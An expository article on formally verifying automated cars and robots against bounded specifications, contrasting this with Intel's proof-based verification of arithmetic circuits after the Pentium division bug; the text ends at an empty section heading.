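# Formal verification of AI-driven vehicles and robots against bounded performance specifications

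## What verifying a machine against a specification means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers do this routinely, and researchers have verified a complete operating system kernel, seL4. Automated vehicles and robots are harder to verify because they learn much of their behaviour from data and work among people and objects that nobody has fully described.

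*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs that a verifier needs: a description of the machine, a description of its surroundings and the property to prove. The two descriptions together form the model. The property is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. The verifier outputs "yes" or "no", and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run in which the property fails. A proof applies only to the model and cannot show whether the model resembles a real road or kitchen.

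### One car behind another

For a car following another in a single lane, an obvious specification is that it never hits the car in front. Proving this requires a description of how the cars move. Speed determines how position changes, acceleration determines how speed changes, and at intervals a controller in the rear car picks a new acceleration from what it senses. Braking changes the gap between the cars, which changes the controller's next measurement and therefore its next command. Engineers call the machine and its surroundings together a closed loop. Studying the controller alone would leave out the motion that determines whether the cars collide.

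The model also has to limit what the front car can do. Such a limit is an environment assumption, a condition on the world outside the machine that the proof takes as given. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, assume that the front car never brakes harder than some rate B and never reverses. They then work out the smallest gap from which the rear car can always stop in time:

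d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during the response time, then brakes at no less than b. The first two terms give the distance it covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), with a response time of one second, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then about 77 metres.

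A proof by induction shows that a car using this formula never hits the car ahead. While the gap is at least d, the rear car may drive without restriction. Once the gap falls below d, the rear car may accelerate by no more than a for ρ seconds, and then it must brake by at least b until the gap is at least d again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still below d, it must remain stopped. The definition of d rules out a collision during any such episode, and each episode ends with the rear car either at a safe gap or stationary. The same argument then applies to the next episode, so the proof covers a drive of any length.

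Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a similar theorem with software that checks every step of the proof. Their assumptions fit in a paragraph. The cars share one straight lane and have the same length L. Neither car reverses, exceeds a top speed, or accelerates or brakes beyond fixed limits. The rear car can always brake with at least a certain force, and its controller runs at least once every T seconds and works from the true positions and speeds. At the start, the cars are far enough apart for the rear car to stop safely even if the front car brakes as hard as it can. In shorthand, the theorem reads

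assumptions → [model] (distance between the cars ≥ L)

where the model in square brackets means "after every possible run of the model". The distance is between matching points on the two cars, so a value of L means that they are just touching. The controller in this theorem may choose any acceleration that passes a safety check, and brakes when its choice fails the check. Control and motion alternate any number of times in the model, so the result has no time limit.

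### Testing and proof

A test runs the machine in some cases, while a proof covers every case the model allows. Prebet and colleagues saw this difference when they turned from their idealised controller to neural networks. They trained one to drive the rear car in highway-env, a public driving simulator, where it performed flawlessly. They then made the front car brake hard and gave the rear car only the weakest brakes the specification permits. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all of them from starting positions in which timely braking would have prevented a collision. Cars in the simulator seldom brake sharply, so the network had had little chance to learn how to respond.

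The researchers trained a second network with frequent emergency braking, and it completed 1,000 hard-braking runs without a crash. A verification tool still found 11,059 regions of input in which the network's choice violated the proved safety condition. Simulations started from those regions, again with a hard-braking front car, produced 8,713 crashes that the earlier runs had missed.

In 40 of the hard-braking cases, the car crashed even when it braked fully from the start, which the theorem rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator computed motion in coarse time steps, and they disappeared when the researchers made the steps finer. Numerical approximations like this are one reason verification researchers insist on sound methods, which report something as proved only if it is true of the model. A sound method may still raise a false alarm or fail to prove something true.

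Testing also has a statistical limit. Suppose a car has an accident with probability p in each hour of driving, independently of other hours. The chance that it drives 1/p hours without one is (1 − p)^(1/p). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this is at least 13 percent whenever p is below 0.1, and for very small p it is close to 37 percent. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) remark in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a car which has driven a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails once in a million miles on average would pass the same trial more than a third of the time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will demand no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours. They estimate that testing a car against this target would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and a change to the planning software would restart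 the count.

Road trials can do something no proof can, which is to expose a vehicle to real conditions, including those the modeller forgot. Regulators rely on testing. In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum approved rules for automated driving that call for manufacturers to demonstrate safety through tests in simulation, on tracks and in the real world, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, the date of a notice from the United Nations (2026).

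### How a verified machine can still do harm

The car-following theorems have the form that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give for verification theorems in general: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the two cars, φ includes the limit on the front car's braking, and ψ is the absence of a collision. Russell and colleagues point out that a machine with a correct proof can still behave badly if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement.

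The numbers above illustrate the first failure. Suppose the rear car keeps its 77 metres on the assumption that the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, but the front car has better tyres than anyone allowed for and brakes at 10. The front car then stops 11 metres shorter than the formula predicts, and in the worst case the rear car needs those 11 metres and hits it. The proof contains no error, but it does not cover this case. Assuming a larger B would reduce this risk but lengthen the safe gap. If B is infinite, meaning the front car might stop dead at any moment, the gap grows to 133 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally at such distances.

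Assumptions about the machine's own sensors and brakes can also fail. The car-following proof in *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types* (2024) explicitly assumes that the rear car knows both cars' positions and speeds perfectly and reaches any commanded acceleration at once, neither of which is true of a real car. For robots that run on large learned models, *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) notes that the guarantee from a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that keeps a system inside a safe region, is only as reliable as the state estimate and the model behind it.

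Vehicle engineers have a partial answer in the operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is meant to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses a definition from the engineering body SAE that covers weather, geography, time of day and the features of roads and traffic. Guidance from the University of York asks developers to show that the vehicle is safe within those conditions, and that it can detect when they no longer hold and then reach a safe state. The domain is related to φ but distinct from it. A dry motorway in daylight is part of the domain, whereas the condition that no car ahead brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared is part of φ. Someone still has to show, using measurements of real cars on real roads, that this braking limit holds throughout the domain.

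The second failure can occur even when the world behaves as expected. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from a textbook by Russell and Norvig: a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up. The requirement should have been a clean floor. The specification for the rear car has a similar flaw, because a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies it. The specification also ignores traffic behind the car, so the car could brake violently for no reason, cause a pile-up and still comply.

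The two failures can combine. If a faulty sensor reports an obstacle that is not there, the car may brake to keep its distance. It never hits the car ahead, so ψ holds, but the assumption of accurate sensing was false and the braking endangers the driver behind.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the machine meets its requirement, from validation, which checks whether the requirement is the right one. Russell and colleagues, who call the second one validity, phrase the questions as "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" Proof can answer only the first, because proving that a specification leads to desirable behaviour would require a separate formal definition of "desirable", and that definition would itself be the specification.

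In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in software written by AI agents. They call the difference between what people want and what they wrote down the requirement gap, and the difference between the modelled world and the real one the model gap. A sound proof closes neither of these, only what they call the evaluation gap, in which a checker accepts a program that breaks its stated requirement somewhere within the model. They argue that adding detail to the model does not close the model gap, because the result is still a model and may still omit something important.

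They do allow exceptions where both the purpose and the world have firm limits. An 8-bit adder takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and must return their sum modulo 256. There are 65,536 possible input pairs, each with one right answer, so the requirement and the model can both be complete. The claim covers only the arithmetic. Heat, timing and power consumption would each need a new requirement and a larger model. Arithmetic hardware is about as easy a case as verification gets, but it is still worth proving correct, as Intel's faulty Pentium division circuit showed in 1994.

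### Bounded specifications

A car in traffic has nothing like the adder's table of right answers, and "do the right thing in every situation" cannot go into a verifier because nobody can write "the right thing" as a formula. Seshia and colleagues offer no exact specification even for a module that tells humans from other objects. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, and give keeping a minimum distance from any object as a property that should be straightforward to state. For example, the rear car could be required never to come closer than d metres to the car ahead, provided that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, the rear car's own brakes deliver at least 5, and the measured gap is within half a metre of the true gap. This is a bounded specification, which requires only that a stated quantity stay within a limit under stated assumptions.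 Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, likewise find small, stable requirements such as speed limits and workspace boundaries easier to specify and enforce than the intent behind a new instruction, as long as the machine's state estimates and controls support the check. However, a bounded specification leaves out most of what makes a good driver, and choosing which quantity to bound, and how tightly, takes judgement.

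The limit can be of two kinds. A worst-case bound, such as the gap never falling below d, holds in every run the model allows. A probabilistic bound permits failures but limits their probability, for instance by requiring at most a one-in-a-million chance that the gap falls below d in an hour of driving. Dalrymple and colleagues accept either as a safety guarantee, provided that the probabilistic bound is sound, meaning that the true probability never exceeds it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws the same distinction between systems guaranteed to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

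For a worst-case bound, engineers need to know the hardest that a car ahead will ever brake. For a bound on probability, they also need to know how often cars brake that hard, but they no longer have to plan as though the car in front were always the hardest-braking one on the road.

A proof that ψ holds whenever φ does can also give a probabilistic bound. Since ψ can fail only when φ fails, ψ is at most as likely to fail as φ. Suppose measurements show that the car ahead has at most a one in a million chance per hour of braking harder than 8 metres per second squared, and that the other assumptions always hold. The gap then falls below d with at most that probability. If several assumptions can fail, the probability is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. This is a large part of the practical case for proving things about an imperfect model, because engineers can measure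 how hard cars brake far more easily than they can wait for rare crashes. The measurements can go out of date, however. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the possibility that human drivers will become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them, in which case a braking rate measured before the cars were common would no longer support the bound.

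## How arithmetic circuits are proved correct for every input

A computer can try all 65,536 input pairs of an 8-bit adder in a moment. But processors also work on 80-bit numbers, which form 2¹⁶⁰ possible pairs, or about 10⁴⁸. At its launch speed of 2.66 billion cycles per second, Intel's Core i7 would need more than 10³¹ years to try them all, checking one pair per cycle. Before manufacture, engineers must simulate the chip on other computers, which is far slower. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009) that a simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three cycles per second. Everything a large server farm simulated before manufacture amounted to at most a few minutes of running time on one finished chip.

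An exhaustive check of such a circuit must therefore cover all the cases by reasoning. The proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even works this way. If the numbers are 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, their sum is 2(m + n + 1), which is even for any integers m and n, so one line of algebra covers infinitely many pairs. Proofs about circuits use much longer formulas, and a computer does most of the algebra.

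### The Pentium division error

Intel has concentrated on verifying arithmetic ever since a mistake in its Pentium processor became public in 1994. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) describes how Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, was computing with prime numbers when he noticed that his Pentium gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441. Intel's own testers had found the fault some months earlier, but the company thought it trivial because it affected only about one random division in 9 billion. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, estimated once every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. In December 1994 Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

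Most of the wrong answers were only slightly wrong. One of the worst cases, 4195835/3145727, was off by about one part in 16,000 (Pratt, 1995, *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*).

The fault was in a 2,048-entry lookup table that the chip used for division. Five entries held 0 instead of 2. Intel blamed a script that had dropped them while copying the table into the chip's design. Shirriff read the table from the transistors under a microscope and disagreed. He found sixteen missing entries, eleven of them harmless, in a pattern that matched a mathematical mistake about where the table's upper edge should lie.

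### The proof that the table broke

The Pentium divides in base 4, much as people do long division in base 10. Call the divisor d and the partial remainder p, which starts out equal to the number being divided. The chip first scales both numbers to lie between 1 and 2. At each step it picks a digit q of the quotient, subtracts q times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies what is left by 4:

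next p = 4(p − qd)

Each quotient digit can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. After k steps, the true quotient equals the number formed by the digits so far plus (p/d)/4ᵏ. If p never grows too large compared with d, this last term shrinks towards zero and the digits converge on the true quotient.

The algorithm works as long as p stays between −(8/3)d and (8/3)d. Edelman (1997) proves in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that a correct table keeps p in this range. Staying in the range is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. It holds at the start because p is below 2 and d is at least 1, so p is less than 2d.

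Suppose that p lies between −8/3 d and 8/3 d at the start of a step. A digit q is correct if p − qd lies between −2/3 d and 2/3 d. The digit 2 is correct when p is between 4/3 d and 8/3 d, the digit 1 between 1/3 d and 5/3 d, and the digit 0 between −2/3 d and 2/3 d. The ranges for the negative digits mirror those for the positive ones. The ranges overlap and leave no gaps, so a correct digit always exists. Multiplying p − qd by 4 gives the next p, which again lies between −8/3 d and 8/3 d. The argument has the same form as the car-following proof, where each braking episode ended in a state from which the next could safely begin. The Pentium takes 34 steps, after which the error is below 10⁻²⁰.

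If p = 2.5d, the correct digit is 2, which leaves 0.5d. Multiplying by 4 gives a next remainder of 2d, which is within the limit. If the table supplies 0 instead, the chip subtracts nothing and the next remainder is 10d. No later digits can correct this, because even if they were all 2, they would account for only 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3 times the divisor. The negative digits only give the algorithm a choice between two correct digits where the ranges overlap. They don't let it correct its mistakes, though Edelman notes that this is a popular belief.

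On the faulty chips, the error occurred at remainders just below 8/3 d. The chip could reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it in the table, and only when the divisor had 1s in its fifth through tenth binary places. Pratt found that the first wrong digit could not appear before the ninth step, so the answers were still nearly right.

Testing was poorly suited to finding this error. Random inputs would rarely hit a bad entry, and engineers who believe an entry is unreachable do not write a test to reach it. Pratt is just as critical of proofs checked by hand, which he thinks reassure people so much that they see little need for a machine-checked proof.

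### Simulating a circuit with symbols

Intel came to rely on symbolic simulation, which extends the ordinary simulation that chip designers already use. In an ordinary simulation, the engineer puts a 0 or a 1 on each input wire of a modelled circuit and computes the output. In a symbolic simulation, the engineer can instead put a variable on a wire, such as a, which stands for both possibilities. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so given a and 1 it outputs a, and given a and b it outputs the formula "a and b". Each output wire ends up with a formula in terms of the inputs. If these formulas agree with the specification, the circuit is correct for every value of the variables, so 160 variables are enough to cover every pair of 80-bit numbers.

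The formulas would become unmanageable if they had to describe the whole chip. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) explains how Intel's engineers avoid this by putting the value X, meaning "unknown", on wires that should not matter to the operation. An AND gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, because the unknown value makes no difference, but with inputs 1 and X it outputs X. A simulation with X's is an over-approximation, which means it covers everything the modelled circuit can do and possibly some things it cannot. Anything the engineers prove about the simulation is therefore also true of the circuit. If an X reaches an output that matters, the proof fails, and they have to replace some of the X's with variables.

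The simulator also has to detect when two different-looking formulas are equivalent. It can do this by storing each formula as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests the variables one at a time in a fixed order, branches on whether each is 0 or 1, and ends at the formula's value. Once the software has merged duplicate parts and removed tests that make no difference, each function has exactly one diagram for a given variable order. For example, a simple adder passes carries from digit to digit, while a faster design computes them in parallel. The two are wired differently, but their diagrams are identical, which proves that they compute the same function.

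Diagrams for adders stay small, but those for multipliers grow exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the variable order. Bryant (1996), in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit*, considers the diagrams impractical for multipliers much beyond 16 bits. Dividers have a similar problem.

Bryant avoided this problem for the Pentium by checking a single division step. He modeled the step with about 1,100 logic gates, using a reconstruction that the engineer Tim Coe had worked out from the Pentium's wrong answers. The specification came from Edelman's proof: if |p| is at most 8d/3 before the step, then the next p equals 4(p − qd) and also satisfies this bound. The software checked this for every possible remainder and divisor in about ten minutes on a workstation of the time. The check succeeded with the correct table and failed with the five faulty entries. Checking one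 step is enough because the induction extends the result to all the others.

### Taking multiplication and division apart

Bryant's check did not cover the rest of the divider, such as rounding. To verify a complete multiplier or divider, Intel's engineers split it into parts small enough for BDDs, then proved that the parts together give the right answer.

In pen-and-paper multiplication, one multiplies the first number by each digit of the second and then adds up the rows. Hardware multipliers do much the same, and engineers call the rows partial products. In *Formal Verification of the Pentium 4 Floating-Point Multiplier* (2002), Kaivola and Narasimhan divided the circuit between the part that produces the partial products and the part that adds them. They first checked that each partial product is correct for all inputs. Then they disconnected the wires that carry the partial products,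 put fresh variables on them, and checked that the rest of the circuit adds and rounds correctly. The fresh variables could take values that the first part never produces, so they had to assume limits on those values. They proved separately that the last partial product stays within its limits.

They still had to show that the partial products add up to the product of the two original numbers. BDDs cannot do this, but algebra can. If the second number has digits y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on in some base B, then

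x(y₀ + y₁B + y₂B² + …) = xy₀ + xy₁B + xy₂B² + …

for numbers of any length. The engineers proved this part in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof that a person has written. Most of the effort went into showing that the hardware's unusual way of splitting a number into digits is correct.

Division needs a theorem prover for a similar reason. *Proof Engineering in the Large* (Kaivola and Kohatsu, 2001) describes the verification of the Pentium 4's divider. The proof uses an invariant that includes the quotient so far multiplied by the divisor, and BDDs cannot handle this multiplication. Kaivola and Kohatsu used BDDs to check how each step changes the quotient and remainder, and the theorem prover to show that such changes preserve the invariant. The proof for the first operation took about 15,000 lines, 85 percent of them theorem proving. Covering all roughly twenty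 operations took 45,000 lines and two and a half person-years. The engineers found no errors in the original design, but the same proofs later revealed several in a chip derived from it. The theorem prover also revealed a gap in their specification of rounding that they had long missed despite close reading, which supports Pratt's suspicion of checks by hand.

Another reason to combine the methods is that a circuit handles only bits, while the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic defines answers in terms of real numbers. As Harrison (2007) explains in *Floating-Point Verification*, the result should be the exact answer, rounded in a stated way. Someone therefore has to prove that the bits represent the right real number. The standard still helps verifiers a great deal because it defines the right answer almost completely, and no comparable definition exists for a car that has learned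 to drive.

### Replacing tests in the Core i7

Intel at first used formal verification alongside full testing. For the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues made it the main way of checking the execution cluster, the part of each processor core that carries out computations. The cluster implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, the elementary operations into which the chip translates a program's instructions. The team wrote a formal specification for each microinstruction and proved that, under stated assumptions, the circuit's result always matches it. Symbolic simulation alone was enough for most microinstructions. Floating-point addition had to be split into cases, and multiplication and division had to be broken into smaller parts, as before.

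The team dropped coverage-driven testing of the cluster, in which engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and run random inputs until nearly all of those situations have occurred. Some simpler simulation continued, mostly early in the project. Verification took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working at a time, perhaps slightly more than on a typical testing team. Because the design kept changing, the engineers reran a selection of the proofs every night and all of them every week.

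Many of the proofs relied on assumptions about the circuit's state or the signals from the rest of the chip. The engineers justified the assumptions about the circuit's state by proving an invariant with roughly 800 parts. They turned the assumptions about outside signals into automatic checks that ran during ordinary simulations of the whole chip. These checks revealed that many of the assumptions were wrong or too restrictive.

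Three bugs still reached the first manufactured chips, the fewest of any cluster in the design:

- **An incomplete specification.** When the chip passed a certain kind of data directly to a floating-point store operation, it signalled an event incorrectly if the data represented negative infinity. The specification of the store had left open when the event should occur, so the proof accepted any behaviour.
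- **Unfinished work.** The chip can run two program threads at once. If both announced at the same moment whether they were in 64-bit mode, the chip could record one thread's setting for both. The team had not yet verified that piece of logic when the design went to the factory.
- **A faulty protocol.** For certain memory accesses, the chip reported the wrong type of fault. The execution cluster correctly followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself did not produce the result that the processor's architecture requires.

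Tests of the whole chip caught two other bugs that the proofs had missed. In one case, the designers and the verifiers had both reused material from an earlier project and overlooked the same intended change, so the circuit matched its specification and both were wrong. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five missed bugs to incorrect specifications, two to unfinished work, and none to the method itself. They think mechanically comparing the formal specifications with the reference model used in simulation would probably have caught at least two of them.

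A circuit can also match a correct specification and still fail physically. Some early Intel 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers incorrectly at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock frequency. Shirriff attributes this to a layout that left too little electrical margin. A model that treats every wire as exactly 0 or 1 cannot reveal such a fault, which is partly why Intel still checks the manufactured chip.

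### A leak that correctness did not rule out

In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that extract secret data from processors even when every instruction gives the right result. Bar Kama and Kaivola then asked whether the output of an operation in Intel's execution cluster could contain data left behind by an earlier one, a question the existing proofs did not cover.

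If a specification fixes the whole output for every input, a proof of correctness rules out leftover data from earlier operations, because the output can depend only on the operation's own inputs. But designers often leave part of an output unspecified. For example, an 8-bit operation on a 16-bit connection may leave the upper eight bits free to take any value. To save power, modern chips also stop the clock in parts of a circuit that an operation does not need, and those parts keep their old contents. If an 8-bit operation follows a 16-bit one, the upper half of the second result can contain data from the first. The proof of correctness still succeeds because the specification allows any value there.

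Symbolic simulation made it easy to look for such leaks, because each variable's name shows which wire it came from and when. The new check flagged any output whose formula contained an X or a variable from outside the operation's own inputs, without requiring the engineers to say what the unspecified bits should be. Of about 2,000 operations they examined, 10.6 percent had outputs that were at least partly unspecified, and 2.2 percent failed the check. A failure could be a false alarm, because the simulation allows some behaviour that the circuit does not have. But the engineers traced the failures and found several real ways for data to leak within the cluster, all previously unknown, which they reproduced in ordinary simulation. The work took about two months, and Intel dealt with the leaks before the processor was finished.

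### Industrial practice in 2025 and 2026

Symbolic simulation has been the main method of formally verifying the execution clusters of Intel's Core processors for more than twenty years, according to Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022) in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation*. A typical cluster now has more than 5,000 microinstructions. In *Formal that "Floats" High*, Mohanty, Viswambharan and Gadde (2025) describe equivalence checking as a common way to verify floating-point hardware, a task they say remains challenging. In equivalence checking, software tries to prove that a circuit gives the same results as a simpler program written in C.

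Much of the difficulty still comes from multiplication. The fused multiply-add, a central operation in AI chips, computes A × B + C and rounds only once, at the end. Phadke and Eranki (2025) describe in *Navigating Complexity to Convergence* how they verified one such unit at Intel. They first compared the whole circuit with a C program, but the software had reached no answer after as long as 48 hours. They then identified restrictions that the surrounding hardware places on the unit's inputs, checked them at the unit's boundary, and used them to exclude impossible cases from the search.

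Next they separated the inputs that bypass the multiplier, such as zeros, from those that use it. An earlier attempt had split the bypass inputs into 77 cases, and 57 were still unresolved after more than 20 hours. With a finer split into 156 cases, the checks finished in four to five hours. For the remaining inputs, they verified the multiplier on its own and then replaced it with a simpler model with the properties they had proved. This took another 8 to 12 hours of computing. They estimate that a complete proof takes four to six weeks of work, compared with 12 to 14 weeks by the usual methods.

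Other researchers are trying to automate more of the work. One approach, used in *Divider verification using symbolic computer algebra* (2023), is to write the specification as a polynomial and substitute the circuit's gates into it, working backwards from the outputs to the inputs. But according to *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026), leading automatic solvers still hit a "multiplier wall" on the fused multiply-add. The project uses solvers for the parts they can handle and the theorem prover Lean for multiplication, much as Intel's engineers divided the work for the Pentium 4 more than two decades earlier.

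## Why the same procedure fails for learned machines in the physical world

Intel's proofs depended on five properties of arithmetic hardware. A circuit has a finite number of discrete states. A mathematical standard defines almost every right answer. The engineers have an exact description of the circuit. They can split it into parts, verify each part and combine the results. The hardware keeps electrical noise from changing the 0s and 1s that the proofs describe. A car or robot that learns its behaviour has none of these properties in full. Some of the gaps matter less than they seem to, but others prevent anyone from verifying such a machine the way Intel verifies a multiplier.

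### States that nobody has listed

A circuit with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, which may be an enormous number, but the engineers know what every bit is. On a road, positions and speeds can take infinitely many values. A proof can still cover infinitely many values, as the car-following theorem does by using algebra to cover every possible gap and speed. Deciding which quantities to include is harder. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even define all the variables that matter to a car in rush-hour city traffic.

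Volvo tested its system for detecting large animals on moose in Sweden, then discovered a missing variable when its researchers tried it on kangaroos at the Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve in Canberra. The system used the ground as a reference to judge an animal's distance, ITS International reported in 2017. David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, explained that a kangaroo in mid-hop looked further away than it was, then looked closer when it landed. According to The Drive, the tests on moose hadn't revealed this weakness because moose stay fairly level with the surface they walk on.

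The error can be large. Suppose a camera sits 1.4 metres above a flat road, and the software estimates distance from the angle at which the camera sees the animal's feet. If the feet are actually y metres off the ground, the estimate is the true distance multiplied by 1.4/(1.4 − y). For a moose, y is zero and the estimate is correct. A kangaroo 30 metres away and 0.7 metres in the air appears to be 60 metres away, and when it lands it appears to jump 30 metres towards the car.

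A proof about the car's braking would have assumed some limit on the error in measured distance, and the Swedish tests would have supported that limit. Kangaroos are a common hazard in Australia, where they account for 80 percent of collisions with animals, according to the National Roads and Motorists' Association. Mogg reported that, besides the problem of hopping, Pickett said kangaroos were hard to recognise at all because they have distinctly different shapes when sitting, standing and moving.

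Chip verifiers can let an unknown take any value, as Intel's engineers do with an X. Seshia and colleagues expect the same approach to produce too many false alarms in traffic to be useful. If an unidentified object may do anything, it may appear in front of the car in the next instant, and no way of driving is safe. Engineers therefore have to assume limits on what the surroundings can do, and any of these assumptions may be false.

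Seshia and colleagues suggest choosing assumptions that the car can check as it drives, and collecting data to improve the model of its surroundings. This would help with many wrong assumptions, but a car can only check quantities it measures. A car that used the ground as its reference for every distance would have had no independent way to notice that a kangaroo was in the air.

### Requirements that resist definition

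No standard defines a pedestrian in terms of the pixels in a camera image, the way the IEEE standard defines the result of a division. Suppose engineers define a pedestrian as an upright, moving object between 1 and 2 metres tall, and prove that the car never comes within a metre of one. The car could then run over someone who had fallen in the road and still meet its specification.

Seshia and colleagues propose requiring the whole vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every object. This avoids the need to define a pedestrian, but someone still has to define an object. If the definition includes drifting leaves and plastic bags, the car will brake for them, perhaps with another car close behind. If it excludes them, someone has to specify how a plastic bag differs from a small animal.

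For the learned component itself, Seshia and colleagues would accept a "likely specification", which software infers from examples of the component's behaviour. That is good enough to guide testing, but any mistakes in the examples would carry over into a proof based on it. They also note that verifiers usually state requirements that a system either meets or does not, whereas machine-learning engineers usually train a network to reduce a loss. A network can achieve a very low average loss over millions of examples and still break a rule in a few of them.

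Chips and learned machines differ in degree here, since specification errors also let bugs into the Core i7. Once Intel's engineers noticed the discrepancy, however, they could look up the right answer, while engineers working on a learned machine may have no reference to consult.

### A machine described only by its numbers

Engineers can describe a trained neural network exactly by its weights and the operations that combine them. In that narrow sense, they know the network as well as Intel knows a circuit. But the large models now used in robots have billions of weights, and checking even much smaller networks can take an impractical amount of computing.

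The weights also lack the structure that helped with the multiplier. An engineer can point to the wires that carry a partial product and state what their values should be. Nobody designed the values inside a network, so there is usually no such statement to prove. As a result, a network can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice, and reading the weights would not reveal this weakness. Seshia and colleagues consider it a serious concern for driving.

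Learned machines also change. When a manufacturer retrains a network on new data, a proof about the old weights no longer applies. Seshia and colleagues say engineers can either prove something that will remain true as the system learns or repeat the verification after each change. Intel's engineers repeated the verification as they changed the Core i7, but its circuit stopped changing when it went to the factory.

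The physical half of the machine has no exact description. The earlier car-following example assumed that the rear car's brakes can slow it by at least 5 metres per second squared. If worn tyres on a wet road reduce this to 4, the car needs about 26 metres more to stop, which is a third of the 77-metre gap the formula prescribed. The controller's software has not changed and the proof about it is still valid, but the proof only covers cars that can brake at least as hard as it assumed.

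### Parts that depend on the world

It seems that engineers could divide an automated car into parts, as Intel's engineers did with the Pentium 4's multiplier. The camera software measures the gap to the car ahead, the planner chooses an acceleration, and the brakes and engine carry it out. Engineers can prove that the planner is safe if the measured gap is within half a metre of the true one.

They then have to show that the camera software is always that accurate. The engineers could prove the limits of a partial product from the circuit alone, because it depends only on the numbers being multiplied. But the error in a measured gap also depends on glare, dirt on the lens and whatever is on the road, so they have to measure it instead. Some designs can't be split at the gap measurement at all, because a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may contain no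 signal that represents the gap.

The same difficulty arises between machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) points out that a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, because those cars may not behave exactly as people do. For example, two automated cars might each have an excellent record in ordinary traffic, but one has learned that human drivers slow down when it edges into a gap, and the other holds its speed when a car does this.

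It is still possible to build a safe whole from safe parts. In a line of cars that all follow the rule from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, each car is safe as long as the one in front brakes no harder than B. If every car also keeps its own braking below B, the proofs for individual cars combine into a proof for a line of any length. This works because each car's behaviour has an explicit limit that the car behind can rely on. Behaviour that a network has learned from data has no such limit. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues wrote that engineers had theories for composing digital circuits and embedded systems but none yet for systems based on AI.

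### Noise that gets through

A digital circuit treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. Each gate outputs a clean voltage even when its input is slightly off, so small disturbances don't add up. A verifier can therefore usually ignore the physics of a chip.

The protection is very good but imperfect, as an attack called Rowhammer shows. Common memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. An attacker who repeatedly accesses certain rows can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits that the attacking program never accessed. Attackers can use this to extract cryptographic keys. The problem has grown as manufacturers have packed memory more densely, and attackers have found ways around successive defences. A proof that a program never changes a certain value in memory assumes that memory keeps what is written to it. Rowhammer violates that assumption,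 so it can change the value despite the proof.

Robots have far less protection against small errors. A robot whose heading estimate is wrong by one degree will be 17 centimetres off course after 10 metres. If it tracks its position by counting wheel turns, every slip on a smooth floor adds to the error, and nothing in the mechanics corrects it.

Feedback can partly make up for this. A robot that repeatedly measures its distance from a wall can correct each small drift before it grows, much as a logic gate restores a degraded voltage. Control engineers have long relied on this correction, and it is a good reason to verify the closed loop instead of the controller alone. But the correction is only as good as the measurement. Volvo's cars measured the kangaroo's distance repeatedly, and the estimate still swung back and forth with every hop.

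### From a model to a real machine

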